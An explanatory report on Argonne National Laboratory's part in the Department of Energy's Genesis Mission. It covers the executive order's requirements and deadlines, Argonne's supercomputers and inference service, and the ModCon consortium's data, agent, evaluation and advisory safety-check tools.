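# Argonne National Laboratory and the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission

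## What the executive order requires and how Argonne got its tasks

The Genesis Mission is a US government program to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, and the Department of Energy (DOE) runs it day to day. Its goal is to make American research and engineering twice as productive, with twice the impact, within ten years, according to DOE's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). To do this, DOE is linking the supercomputers, data, AI models and automated equipment of its 17 national laboratories into one shared system. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, leads the consortium that builds the system's shared models and tools and is the planned site of the mission's largest AI supercomputer.

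DOE's Office of Science supports more basic research in the physical sciences than any other body in the country, and DOE puts its scientific and technical workforce at roughly 40,000. DOE owns the national laboratories but hires contractors to run nearly all of them. UChicago Argonne, LLC has run Argonne since 2006. In July 2026, DOE renewed the company's contract for five years from 1 October, as the University of Chicago reported in *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*.

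Argonne grew out of the Manhattan Project. At the end of September 2025, it had about 3,800 employees, including some 1,500 scientists and engineers, and spending of $1.2 billion, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Advancing U.S. Energy Leadership*. It operates six user facilities, large instruments that outside researchers can apply to use. One houses the Aurora supercomputer, and another is a very bright X-ray source. Before the mission existed, Argonne had already started AuroraGPT, a project to train language models for science on Aurora. It had also helped found the Trillion Parameter Consortium, an international group of laboratories, universities and companies working on very large scientific models.

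### The Platform

The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), fills five pages. At its center is the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform). Under section 3 the Secretary of Energy must establish and operate it, and it has to provide six things "in an integrated manner":

1. high-performance computing, both DOE's own supercomputers and secure cloud services, with enough capacity for training large models, running simulations and inference (running a trained model to get answers);
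2. AI frameworks for modeling and analysis, including AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out steps themselves;
3. computational tools, such as predictive models, simulations and software that optimizes designs;
4. foundation models for particular scientific fields, meaning large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks;
5. secure access to datasets, whether federal, open or proprietary, along with synthetic data that DOE's computers generate;
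6. experimental and production tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI directs or assists.

The six are meant to feed into one another. In a search for a new alloy, for example, an agent would propose compositions and a foundation model would predict their strength. Simulations on a supercomputer would then check the best candidates. A robotic laboratory would make and test the few that passed, and its measurements would go back into the training data. Darío Gil, the DOE official who directs the mission, described the plan at the launch as "one closed-loop system", though the order does not set out this loop in one place.

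Most of the parts existed at one laboratory or another before November 2025. Integration is the new demand. The Secretary must see to it that all DOE resources used for the mission become part of a single secure platform, so a supercomputer at Argonne and a dataset at another laboratory should be reachable by the same route. (Readers who go to DOE's recent pages will find "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the order has "AI". The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) for the mission's first anniversary uses it throughout.)

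### Who is in charge

The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, is responsible for carrying out the mission within DOE. The order let him hand daily operations to a senior political appointee, and he chose Gil, the Under Secretary for Science. Gil still held the post on 20 November 2026, when Zhang (2026) published an interview with him, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has "general leadership" of the mission. In practice, he coordinates the other federal agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body, and issues guidance to keep the work in line with national objectives. In its anniversary fact sheet, DOE describes itself as leading the mission "in coordination with" the adviser. The order's text is consistent with both descriptions. Kratsios has a say in what the mission works on and brings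 in other agencies, while the Secretary is responsible for the Platform. The Secretary's authority matters more for Argonne because DOE owns the laboratory and funds most of its work.

The choice of research problems shows how the split works. The Secretary draws up a list of at least 20 "science and technology challenges of national importance". The list has to span a set of priority domains, of which the order gives six:

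- advanced manufacturing
- biotechnology
- critical materials
- nuclear fission and fusion energy
- quantum information science
- semiconductors and microelectronics

Kratsios then has 30 days to review the list and work with the other agencies to expand it. After that, participating agencies must use the Platform for research on the listed challenges, as far as their budgets and legal missions allow. The Secretary reviews the list every year. By November 2026, the list had grown from 26 challenges to 33, and 20 federal agencies were taking part. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), some of those agencies are contributing their own funding opportunities, specialized datasets and research facilities while relying on the Platform that DOE builds.

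### Rules for outside partners

The order relies on companies and universities to do much of the work alongside the laboratories. Section 5 therefore directs the Secretary to set up ways for them to join, such as cooperative research and development agreements, the standard contracts under which a federal laboratory and a company share a project. The Secretary must also write standard agreements for partnerships, data use and model sharing, and settle who owns, licenses and commercializes the mission's results, including inventions from AI-directed experiments. Finally, the Secretary must vet people who ask for access and impose uniform security and data-access rules on non-federal users, covering classified information, privacy and export controls.

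This part of the order calls for rules but does not set them out, and it has no deadline. A company reading the order in November 2025 could not have learned whether it would own a material that its model discovered on Argonne's equipment. DOE went ahead with partners anyway. On 18 December 2025, less than four weeks after the signing, its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) made the first large group of them public.

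### Deadlines, and no money

Elsewhere the order is stricter about time. Counting from 24 November 2025, the Secretary's deadlines fall on these dates:

| Date | Time allowed | What the Secretary must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 January 2026 | 60 days | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | 90 days | Identify the computing, storage and networking available to the mission, including from industry |
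| 24 March 2026 | 120 days | Identify a first set of data and models, and plan how to add datasets from other agencies, universities and companies |
| 22 July 2026 | 240 days | Review which laboratories have robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct |
| 21 August 2026 | 270 days | Seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability of the Platform for at least one challenge |
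| 24 November 2026 | 1 year | Submit the first annual report to the President |

The August date, which people outside DOE tend to watch, is a looser requirement than it looks. The Secretary has to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version on one of the 20 or more challenges, if funding is available. The order doesn't define "initial operating capability" or set a performance level for the Platform, so almost any working demonstration that connected data, a model and a computer could count.

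The annual report must cover the Platform's status, progress in integrating the laboratories, the number and kind of users, measurable scientific results, and the outcomes of partnerships. It goes to the President through Kratsios and the White House budget director, but the order does not require anyone to publish it. Outsiders also cannot enforce the order's deadlines in court, because section 7 rules out any enforceable right against the government.

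The order's opening section compares the mission in urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project, but the order provides no money and could not, since only Congress can appropriate federal funds. Some version of the phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears seven times in the five pages. It applies to the August demonstration, the expanded challenge list and the fellowships, among other things, and to the order as a whole. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, pointed out the lack of committed funding the day after the signing. DOE had to start with money that Congress had already approved for something else, or for something very similar.

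### Where Argonne's tasks came from

The order refers to "DOE national laboratories" as a group and does not name Argonne or any other individual laboratory. Argonne got its part through DOE awards, partnerships with companies and, later, open competitions for research projects. The most important award goes back to a law that Congress passed four months before the order.

That law is Public Law 119-21, the tax and spending act of July 2025, better known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. (DOE calls it the Working Families Tax Cut in its press releases.) Section 50404, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025), directs the Secretary of Energy to "mobilize National Laboratories to partner with industry sectors" in curating DOE's scientific data, so that it is clean and structured enough for AI models to use. It also directs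 the Secretary to begin "seed efforts" toward self-improving AI models for science and engineering, powered by that data. The models must then be made available to the scientific community through an "American science cloud". Congress appropriated $150 million for this work, available until 30 September 2026. The section does not define "self-improving", which left DOE considerable freedom to interpret the term.

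DOE chose to meet the law's requirements by creating a consortium, although the statute does not use that word. On 22 August 2025 it issued a call, *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* (2025), for a single lead laboratory to operate the consortium, with up to $30 million over two years. Only DOE's national laboratories could apply, each could submit one proposal as leader, and proposals were due by 15 September. A companion call covered the American Science Cloud (AmSC), a shared online environment now led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

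Argonne won leadership of the ModCon consortium before Trump signed the order. The group's page, *The Transformational AI Models Consortium*, was last updated on 22 October 2025, a month before the signing, and lists Argonne as leader and Rick Stevens, who heads the laboratory's computing directorate, as director.

The law also called for industry to take part, but DOE's August call had been for laboratories. On 13 November 2025, eleven days before the order, DOE turned to companies with its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), a non-binding form of market research. DOE said it intended to establish a "public-private consortium" under section 50404 and asked AI developers, other businesses, investors and research organizations how to set it up. It asked whether partners should fine-tune general-purpose language models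 on DOE's data, or whether such models would soon improve so much that custom versions became unnecessary. It also asked whether a language model should call a specialized scientific model as a tool, or whether developers should train the two together. On legal matters, it asked which rights in inventions and data would encourage companies to take part, and how DOE could let them train models on sensitive or proprietary data without exposing it. Replies were due on 14 January 2026, so DOE was still collecting opinions on intellectual property policy when the order instructed it to set clear policies.

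DOE publicly combined the older program with the new mission on 10 December 2025. *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) describes the consortium and AmSC as "cornerstones" of the Genesis Mission, funded under the July law and other DOE appropriations. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported $30 million for Argonne to run the consortium and noted that the wider set of awards appeared to mix new initiatives with earlier plans, since DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024. Representative Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, credited the July law with "helping to kickstart Genesis". Argonne would very probably be leading this consortium without the order. The order added a timetable, a director with a mandate across all 17 laboratories, and an instruction to other agencies to use the result.

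On the day the order was signed, Argonne was also working with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the software company Oracle to host a very large AI system, Solstice, according to a statement attached to DOE's launch announcement, Argonne National Laboratory's *Energy department launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to transform American science and innovation*. The laboratory was deploying three more AI systems with commercial partners.

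Research projects make up the rest, and most of these postdate the order. The December 2025 awards included more than a dozen with Argonne scientists, on subjects such as radiation damage in fusion reactors, enzyme design and robot laboratory assistants. DOE then held an open competition, in which Argonne competed with universities, companies and other laboratories. In March 2026 DOE offered $293 million for work on 21 of the challenges, and it received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. It announced the first winners on 22 July, and further awards in October brought the total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Research Projects* lists eight projects that Argonne leads, including one on recycling nuclear fuel and one on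 predicting floods and water supply, and 36 that it joined as a partner. Argonne therefore takes part in about one in seven of the projects and leads fewer than 3 percent of them.

Argonne's work for the mission therefore comes to this:

- **Computing.** Argonne gives mission researchers time on Aurora, runs language models for them as a service, and is developing Solstice and a smaller system, Equinox, with NVIDIA and Oracle.
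- **Shared models.** It leads the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which builds AI tools for the mission's research teams, and helps Oak Ridge build AmSC.
- **Research projects.** Its scientists lead or join several dozen projects in particular fields, from nuclear physics to microelectronics.

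## The computers: what Argonne runs now and what is planned

Aurora is the largest machine that Argonne can offer the mission today. It has about 64,000 Intel GPUs; most large AI models are trained and run on GPUs. On the TOP500 supercomputer ranking test, it performs just over one exaflop, or a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) runs the laboratory's supercomputers and gives out time on them mainly through national competitions. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* describes mission researchers using Aurora to combine simulation, AI and data analysis at large scale. ALCF also has Polaris, a smaller supercomputer, and the AI Testbed, a collection of machines with less common AI chips. The testbed does some of the work of running models for the American Science Cloud (AmSC).

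ALCF keeps language models running through Argonne's inference service, so researchers can send them questions from a chat page or their own programs. Without the service, a researcher would normally have to submit a job, wait in a queue for part of a supercomputer, and then install and load the model.

ALCF first deployed its AI inference service in 2025 and launched it publicly on 26 May 2026, when Collins (2026) announced it in *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*. Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) described the same service as a new platform for access to AI models.

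The service offers roughly 35 models, with about ten loaded at any time, according to *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026). They include open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, Argonne's own AuroraGPT, and specialized models for astronomy and genomes. Because ALCF hosts the models itself, a company can't change one halfway through a study, as can happen with commercial services. This also lets another team rerun the same analysis later. But researchers don't get the companies' strongest models, which are closed.

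ALCF reported that dozens of users ran millions of inference tasks on the service in its early months. One group sent more than 50,000 requests to 15 models to compare them, and finished about 40 percent sooner than it would have by setting up each model by hand. That figure doesn't measure whether the models' answers were useful to science.

### One request, from a laboratory to Argonne and back

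AmSC is meant to let a researcher at one laboratory use data, models and computers at another without negotiating access to each. Oak Ridge leads it, and ORNL's *The Genesis Mission* lists it among the laboratory's core systems for the mission. Argonne contributes the inference service and other computing, and its staff help design AmSC's AI services and connect outside partners.

Suppose a chemist at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, working on an AmSC project, wants a language model to pick out promising molecules from several thousand simulation results.

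1. ALCF adds the chemist to a list of approved users. She does not need an ALCF account. She logs in with her Brookhaven credentials through Globus, a University of Chicago service that many laboratories already use to identify researchers and move their data.
2. Globus gives her program a digital token that stays valid for an extended period, so a long series of requests can run without a new login.
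3. Her program sends the first request to ALCF's gateway. The gateway accepts the same format as OpenAI's commercial service, so software written for that service needs little change.
4. The gateway passes the request to a second Globus tool, which carries it to a suitable machine. There the job scheduler assigns processors. If the model is already loaded, it can start at once, and if not, the request waits while the machine loads it.
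5. The model produces its answer, which returns through the gateway to the chemist's program at Brookhaven.

The service's link to AmSC grew during 2026. ALCF's account of the service's first year described its use for AmSC as a future plan. By June, ALCF director Michael Papka told Woodie that people on Genesis projects at 12 DOE laboratories could use it, including those working on AmSC and ModCon. In August, slides for Argonne's supercomputing course listed seven particle-physics models from an AmSC partnership among those on the service (Argonne National Laboratory, 2026). Scientists elsewhere use other parts of AmSC. The Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in California, reported in *American Science and Security Cloud* that its researchers were already working on the shared platform.

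The same August slides give the hardware behind the service:

| Machine | Type of AI chip | Chips for inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sophia | NVIDIA A100 | 80 |
| Metis | SambaNova SN40L | 96 |
| Minerva | NVIDIA B200 | 64 |
| Tara | NVIDIA GH200 | 2,688 |

Sophia and Metis have 176 chips between them, and Tara adds about 15 times as many to the service, though chips from different makers and generations are only loosely comparable. It isn't certain that all of these systems were open to users in August, because a month earlier ALCF's *AI Inference* listed Minerva and Tara as future additions. Nextgov/FCW also reported that the service would run on Aurora, but ALCF lists Aurora as a separate resource that works alongside it.

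### The October 2025 plan

Minerva and Tara were minor items in a much larger announcement. On 28 October 2025, four weeks before the executive order, DOE, Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle presented a plan for DOE's largest AI supercomputer. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle to Build Largest* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025) describes three phases. Oracle would immediately give DOE researchers access to NVIDIA chips through its own computing service. Equinox, with 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, would follow at Argonne in 2026, with construction to begin at once. NVIDIA (2025) expected it in the first half of that year. Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, would come last and had no public delivery date.

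NVIDIA was to supply the chips, the network between them and much of the software, and Oracle was to build the machines. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* described Oracle as an odd choice because it mainly sells cloud computing, while specialist firms such as HPE usually build one-off supercomputers for laboratories. It was also unclear whether Oracle would manage the machines after building them. Tom's Hardware put Solstice's power consumption at 200 megawatts, or two kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the supporting equipment.

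The financing was also new. DOE spoke of "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry", which suggests that companies would pay for part of Solstice and use part of it. Nobody published how the cost or the computing time would be divided. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, noted that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be located or what research it was for.

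Argonne obtained the three smaller systems through an existing partnership with NVIDIA, HPE and the integrator World Wide Technology, according to Argonne's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Minerva and Tara are for inference, and Janus is for training people to work with AI and supercomputers.

### What 2,200 exaflops means

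NVIDIA advertised a combined 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for Equinox and Solstice. This figure is not directly comparable with Aurora's one exaflop because the two are based on different kinds of arithmetic.

Dividing 2,200 exaflops by 110,000 GPUs gives 20 petaflops each (20 million billion operations a second). NVIDIA's release did not state the precision, but Tom's Hardware reported that the 2,200-exaflop figure is for FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and so allows at most 16 different values. NVIDIA's rating of 20 petaflops for a Blackwell GPU in this format assumes that the chip can skip many zeros in the data. Without that shortcut, the rating is about half.

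Aurora's speed of one exaflop is for arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Many simulations need that precision. A climate or fusion simulation takes millions of small steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so rounding errors can build up and ruin the answer. A trained neural network adds up many contributions and usually tolerates coarse rounding in each, so chipmakers can offer much higher speeds for AI work by using shorter numbers.

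A fairer comparison uses the same precision for both. NVIDIA's specifications for the original Blackwell chip give roughly 40 teraflops at 64 bits, one five-hundredth of the 4-bit figure. At that rate, 110,000 GPUs would reach about 4.4 exaflops, around four times Aurora's speed. This still slightly overstates the new machines' advantage, because it compares their theoretical peak with a speed that Aurora achieved in a test. Equinox and Solstice would still add enormous capacity for training and running AI models, but the gain for traditional simulation would be modest by comparison.

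### What happened to the plan

The order set a February 2026 deadline for identifying the mission's computing resources. In March, Darío Gil, the mission's director, said that neither the federal government nor the universities had enough computing for AI, MeriTalk reported.

The plan for Solstice changed in May. Ian Buck, who runs NVIDIA's supercomputing business, appeared with Energy Secretary Chris Wright at a conference in Washington on 7 May (GovCIO Media, *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*, 2026). According to NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, Solstice would now use 100,000 next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs and reach 5,000 exaflops. That is 50 petaflops per GPU, two and a half times the Blackwell figure. Buck didn't state the numerical precision, but a figure that high makes sense only for low-precision arithmetic, so it can't be compared with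 Aurora's either. NVIDIA's account of the talk described Equinox as "being stood up now".

Argonne's own descriptions were more cautious. In late June, Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* described both machines as "in the planning stages", with Equinox to go into the existing ALCF building. In July, ALCF described them as "in early stages of development". These descriptions are hard to reconcile with the October promise of immediate construction, or with NVIDIA's wording in May. NVIDIA may have been counting preparation and deliveries that Argonne still regarded as planning. Either way, Equinox was not working by the end of the first half of 2026, although NVIDIA had forecast that it would be.

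On 21 July, Argonne published a request for information about a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its campus. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the center would have computing on the scale of 100,000 GPUs, supplied by NVIDIA as "anchor partner". Argonne wanted private investors to finance most of the infrastructure. It estimated that the first phase would need at least $6 billion from them within 18 months, which is five times what the laboratory spends in a year.

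Besides its questions about finance, Argonne asked who could supply, integrate and operate the equipment, and who might reserve or sponsor computing time. It also asked how to govern the center and divide access, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center*. One idea was a consortium of universities and medical centers that would obtain more computing together than any member could alone. Replies were due by 21 August.

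The center is very probably Solstice under a new name, or the institution that would house it, although neither Smith nor Washington Technology mentioned Solstice or Oracle in reporting the request. Both plans have the same number of GPUs, the same site and the same chip supplier, and both rely on private money. If the center were an additional project, Argonne would be planning 200,000 GPUs on one campus while still lacking a financier for half of them.

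That reading leaves Oracle's role uncertain. In October 2025 Oracle was going to build Solstice, but nine months later Argonne was looking for "one or more" private integration or infrastructure partners to do much the same job for a machine of the same size. ALCF still named Oracle as a partner in both systems that July, so the company had not publicly left. It may remain as one of several investors or builders, or keep only Equinox and the cloud access. The request does show that the October partnership had not settled who would pay for and build a 100,000-GPU machine.

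The status of both machines in December 2026 is also unclear, but Equinox was probably not yet open to researchers in late November, and Solstice, which had no known financing in July, was further off. The evidence about Equinox comes from reports on Lux, an AI cluster at Oak Ridge with chips from NVIDIA's rival AMD. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* recorded that Lux became public in the same week as the Argonne plan. On 20 November, Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer, powering everything from nuclear fusion*, reported that Lux was live and described it as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer, which would have been wrong if Equinox had already been in service.

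Lux is a reasonable comparison for Equinox, since both were meant to arrive quickly, ahead of larger machines. Oak Ridge had Lux in use within 13 months of the announcement. Judging Solstice by the same standard would be unfair, because a 200-megawatt machine with billions of dollars of private money behind it is a different kind of project.

### Who would get to use the new center

The most detailed public response to Argonne's request is about access. It came from the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), which represents 112 research computing organizations at American universities and research institutions, some of which run national supercomputing centers. In its letter of 20 August, CASC (2026) warned that even a technically excellent center would fail many researchers if joining it were slow, or if only institutions with the staff and budget to manage a complicated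 process could join.

CASC wanted Argonne to plan accounts, training and user support alongside the hardware. It said researchers should be able to log in with their university identities, and newcomers should have a simple environment for getting a first result before applying for large amounts of computing time. CASC also asked for an affordable tier for academics and students, including those outside the biggest research universities. Smaller institutions could reserve capacity jointly through state and regional computing hubs, without each needing its own agreement with the center.

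CASC's members run many of those hubs and would gain work and standing from the arrangement, but the concern is still serious. Investors who put in $6 billion will want paying customers or computing time of their own, and university groups can't use the hours they take. Argonne has already shown with the inference service that people can use its machines through their home accounts, at least within DOE's laboratories. Extending this to hundreds of universities would mostly require staff and rules. Setting the price of computing time is harder, because it depends on a financing deal that Argonne had yet to make.

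By August, Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* linked to questions and answers about the request. Argonne is not known to have replied publicly to CASC's proposals, and a request for information does not oblige it to.

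## The models: how the Argonne-led consortium works

ModCon, the Department of Energy consortium that Argonne leads, leaves most scientific model building to model teams. Each team brings together several laboratories to build AI models for one field, such as fusion or microelectronics. ModCon supplies the tools, data standards, tests and template contracts that the teams share. It "does not duplicate domain-oriented modeling", according to the founding text it posted in October 2025.

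The Department of Energy's notice of the $30 million award names Rick Stevens, ModCon's director, as principal investigator. The model teams have separate seed funding, according to *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026), a planning paper for a cosmology project. ModCon's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026) lists 16 of these seed teams as of May 2026, including seven led by Argonne scientists. Under the founding text, each team has a short charter that sets its milestones, datasets and tests, and shows its progress in monthly demonstrations and quarterly reviews.

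At an online town hall on 3 April 2026, ModCon (2026) described its four core teams:

| Core team | What it does | Laboratories that lead it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline AI capabilities (BASE) | Builds shared software for agents, data preparation, evaluation, safety, retraining, and reasoning over several kinds of data | Lawrence Berkeley, Pacific Northwest |
| Best Practices for Scientific Workflows | Studies where AI speeds up research, writes guides and runs a leaderboard | Argonne, Oak Ridge |
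| Data Brokers and Standards | Finds DOE datasets and sets standards for describing and sharing them | Jefferson Lab, Idaho, National Laboratory of the Rockies |
| Intellectual Property and Partnership Formation | Writes template agreements and matches companies with laboratories | Argonne, Idaho, SLAC |

Argonne therefore holds the director's post and co-leads two of the four teams. Scientists at Berkeley and Pacific Northwest run BASE, which writes most of the software.

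### One model, from raw data to release

Jean-Luc Vay of Berkeley leads the Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team (MOAT), one of the seed teams, and Argonne takes part. MOAT wants to change how laboratories design and run particle accelerators and the X-ray sources built on them, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon*. It might, for example, build a model that predicts beam quality from an accelerator's settings.

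The team first needs usable data. Operating records may be stored at several laboratories in different formats, with labels that only the local operators understand. ModCon's working definition of "AI-ready" requires only that a program can load the data into a model and that the data comes with a description. The data team sets the standards, and one of its members at Brookhaven acts as MOAT's contact. BASE provides a toolkit that lets researchers direct a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex, to clean and convert the files.

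Each dataset should also have a data card, a short structured description of where the data came from and how to use it. Software can draft the card. People write a longer datasheet for the most important datasets, because it records knowledge that experienced staff never put in the files.

The critical-minerals team, CM2US, tried the data step in April. It uploaded 95 files of tabular data, and the software worked out their structure and turned them into 90 searchable tables. Court Corley of Pacific Northwest, ModCon's deputy director, reports in *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (2026) that building the whole process took less than two hours. The test was small compared with the petabytes in the eight data catalogs that researchers could already search through the mission's central catalog.

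MOAT would then train the model itself. ModCon is preparing guidance on scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance changes with its size, the amount of data and the computing power. These laws help a team avoid training a model too large for its data. Many of the teams want surrogates, which are fast AI models that approximate slow simulations. In an early ModCon survey, seven teams listed surrogates among their top needs, more than listed any other need.

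Agents come in when the team wants to use the model alongside simulations and experiments. In a March demonstration, MOAT linked a language model to a collection of documents and to simulation tools:

1. A user asked a question, and the system retrieved relevant documents.
2. The language model used them to write a plan that called on particular simulation tools.
3. The tools ran and returned their results, such as a file describing the shape of a part.
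4. The system repeated the cycle, with people overseeing it.

Ian Foster of Argonne leads ModCon's work on coordinating larger groups of agents. The goal is to run thousands of models, agents and software calls at once. One building block is Academy, agent software from Argonne and the University of Chicago that Pauloski, Babuji and colleagues (2025) published before ModCon existed. An Academy agent keeps a record of its own state and takes requests from other agents, so one agent can run beside an instrument while another runs on a distant supercomputer.

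In *Agentic AI & Science*, Foster (2026) showed a run in which Academy agents designed porous materials for capturing carbon dioxide. One agent assembled candidates, others checked and refined them, and each used more or fewer processors as its workload changed. The run is evidence that the coordination works, but laboratory tests are needed to determine whether any of the materials is useful.

The demonstrations in April 2026 tested agents on DOE's real machines. In one, a researcher typed a one-line request to train a model on Argonne's Polaris supercomputer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the program, moved the files, submitted the job and reported the result in under two minutes. The trained model recognized handwritten digits with 99.3 percent accuracy. That task is a standard beginner's exercise, so the agent's achievement was handling the login, file transfer and job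 queue unaided.

In a harder test, an agent moved the software for a scientific model called MATEY from Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer to Polaris, which uses a different make of chip. The agent fixed six errors by itself and ran the training in 55 minutes. Corley also recorded that agents could not reliably tell a stalled job from a running one.

Before release, MOAT would test its model with ModCon's evaluation software. The software runs the model on a fixed set of tasks, computes scores such as accuracy, and flags strange answers and violations of known constraints for closer study. Experts in the field can then review the results. Scores go to a public leaderboard, which compares models on tasks that the teams consider important. One benchmark, for agents, comes from MOAT. Others cover tasks such as writing scientific code and marking out regions in images.

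Each benchmark must include its data, software environment, scoring method and a reference solution so that another team can repeat the test. This guards against vague claims of success, but a model that scores well on a chosen task may still save little research time if a project's slow step is elsewhere. ModCon also wants to measure the effect on whole research workflows, and by April it had descriptions of 144 of them from across the laboratories.

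The last step is release through AmSC. MOAT would write a model card stating who made the model, what data went into it, how well it performed and what its limits are. By May, ModCon had assembled more than 350 cards for models and agents. It is developing a search tool that uses them to suggest combinations of models for a given problem. In May, software could produce the cards, but ModCon had not yet connected registration to AmSC's catalog. In November, ModCon's *Transformational AI and Data* described a supported route for contributing models and agents, but the links to the instructions were still marked as upcoming.

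According to the Department of Energy, MOAT's successor, MOAT-Core, received one of the mission's larger Phase II awards in October 2026 to build a shared system that designs and runs accelerators autonomously. At least two other seed teams won Phase II awards: AXESS, which works on microchips for extreme conditions, and the nuclear team Prometheus.

### What "self-improving" means

ModCon's answer to the July 2025 law's undefined call for "self-improving" models is APEIRON, software that keeps a scientific model up to date as new data arrive. Ana Gainaru of Oak Ridge leads the work. ModCon illustrates it with a graph of pulse intensity over time, in which the predictions stop matching the measurements until the model learns from the new data. The cycle has four parts:

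1. APEIRON monitors a scientific workflow as it runs.
2. It checks for drift, which means that new data no longer resemble the training data or that the model's predictions have become worse.
3. When it detects drift, it triggers continual learning, in which the model trains further on the new data.
4. It goes on monitoring the updated model's performance.

An accelerator model needs automatic retraining because operators replace parts and adjust magnets. A model trained on last year's beam can gradually become less accurate. But if the data drift because of a faulty sensor, retraining will fit the model to the sensor's errors. Retraining can also make the model less accurate under old conditions, which a team would notice only if it kept testing on the old data.

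APEIRON retrains an existing model on a narrow subject. Getting better at predicting beam pulses, for example, does not make the model better at AI research. APEIRON is therefore a long way from an AI system that designs its own successor. Such a system would choose a new design, write the training code and produce a model that was better at designing the next one, so each improvement could speed up the one after it.

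The MATEY demonstration is closer to AI doing AI research, because an agent did engineering work for training a model. But the agent moved existing software from one machine to another, and people had chosen both the software and the task.

In April, ModCon said it had built APEIRON and that scientists could connect to it from their own programs. Deployment at scale was still in progress.

### Safety checks that advise

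Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest leads ModCon's safety and security group. Its main product is a set of AI agents that examine a team's model. The first reads the source code, the model's structure and weights, the account of its training, the instructions for running it, and examples of its inputs and outputs. From these it compiles a dossier for the other agents, which do three jobs:

- **Uncertainty.** One agent estimates how far the team can trust the model's predictions. A forecast of a reactor part's lifetime is of little use without a margin of error.
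- **Adversarial testing.** "Red team" agents look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, and "blue team" agents try to defend against the attacks.
- **Explanation.** Another agent helps the team understand how the model gets from particular inputs to its outputs.

A team can run the checks on a laptop, in a testing environment, or automatically whenever someone changes the code. There seems to be real demand for them, since five teams named adversarial evaluation among their top needs, the same number that named help with writing code.

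After the checks, the model team receives a report with suggested actions. ModCon has not described a pass mark, or any person or committee that can hold back a release because of the findings, so the results, as described, are only advisory. A team could choose to set up its own software to reject any change that fails a check. This arrangement falls short of the group's stated aim of developing methods and safeguards that "guarantee safety and security".

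Advice may be enough for a model that predicts the brightness of an X-ray pulse, where a mistake wastes some beam time. Relying on advice alone is harder to defend for a model that controls equipment or designs biological molecules. The checks also depend on what the team provides, and a language model writes the dossier, so a gap or mistake in the dossier can affect every later step.

### How fast Aurora runs a language model

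In April, ModCon reported processing 1.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in 35 minutes as part of its work on agents. It ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 2,048 of Aurora's nodes, the individual computers that make up the machine. The rate was about 667,000 tokens a second, or about 325 a second per node.

The run shows that ModCon can keep a fairly large language model running across roughly a fifth of Aurora at once. That matters for the plan to run thousands of agents, each of which may call a model many times for one task. How good the rate is depends on whether the tokens were input or output, which ModCon did not specify. A model processes many input tokens together but generates output tokens one at a time, so output takes far more time per token.

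The number also doesn't measure scientific value. A model can produce a billion tokens of wrong hypotheses as quickly as right ones. To judge the science, one would need to know what the researchers asked, how many answers passed checks, and whether the researchers reached those answers sooner than they would have without the model.

### Template agreements

ModCon's partnership team took on part of the work on the standard agreements that the executive order called for, with Argonne leading on intellectual property and Idaho on partnerships. By April 2026, DOE had approved several templates:

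- a statement of work of about a page and a half, as a first step between a model team and a company
- a one-page confidentiality agreement for early talks
- one agreement for open science projects and another for projects whose data or results are not open
- an addendum on the use of proprietary or sensitive data

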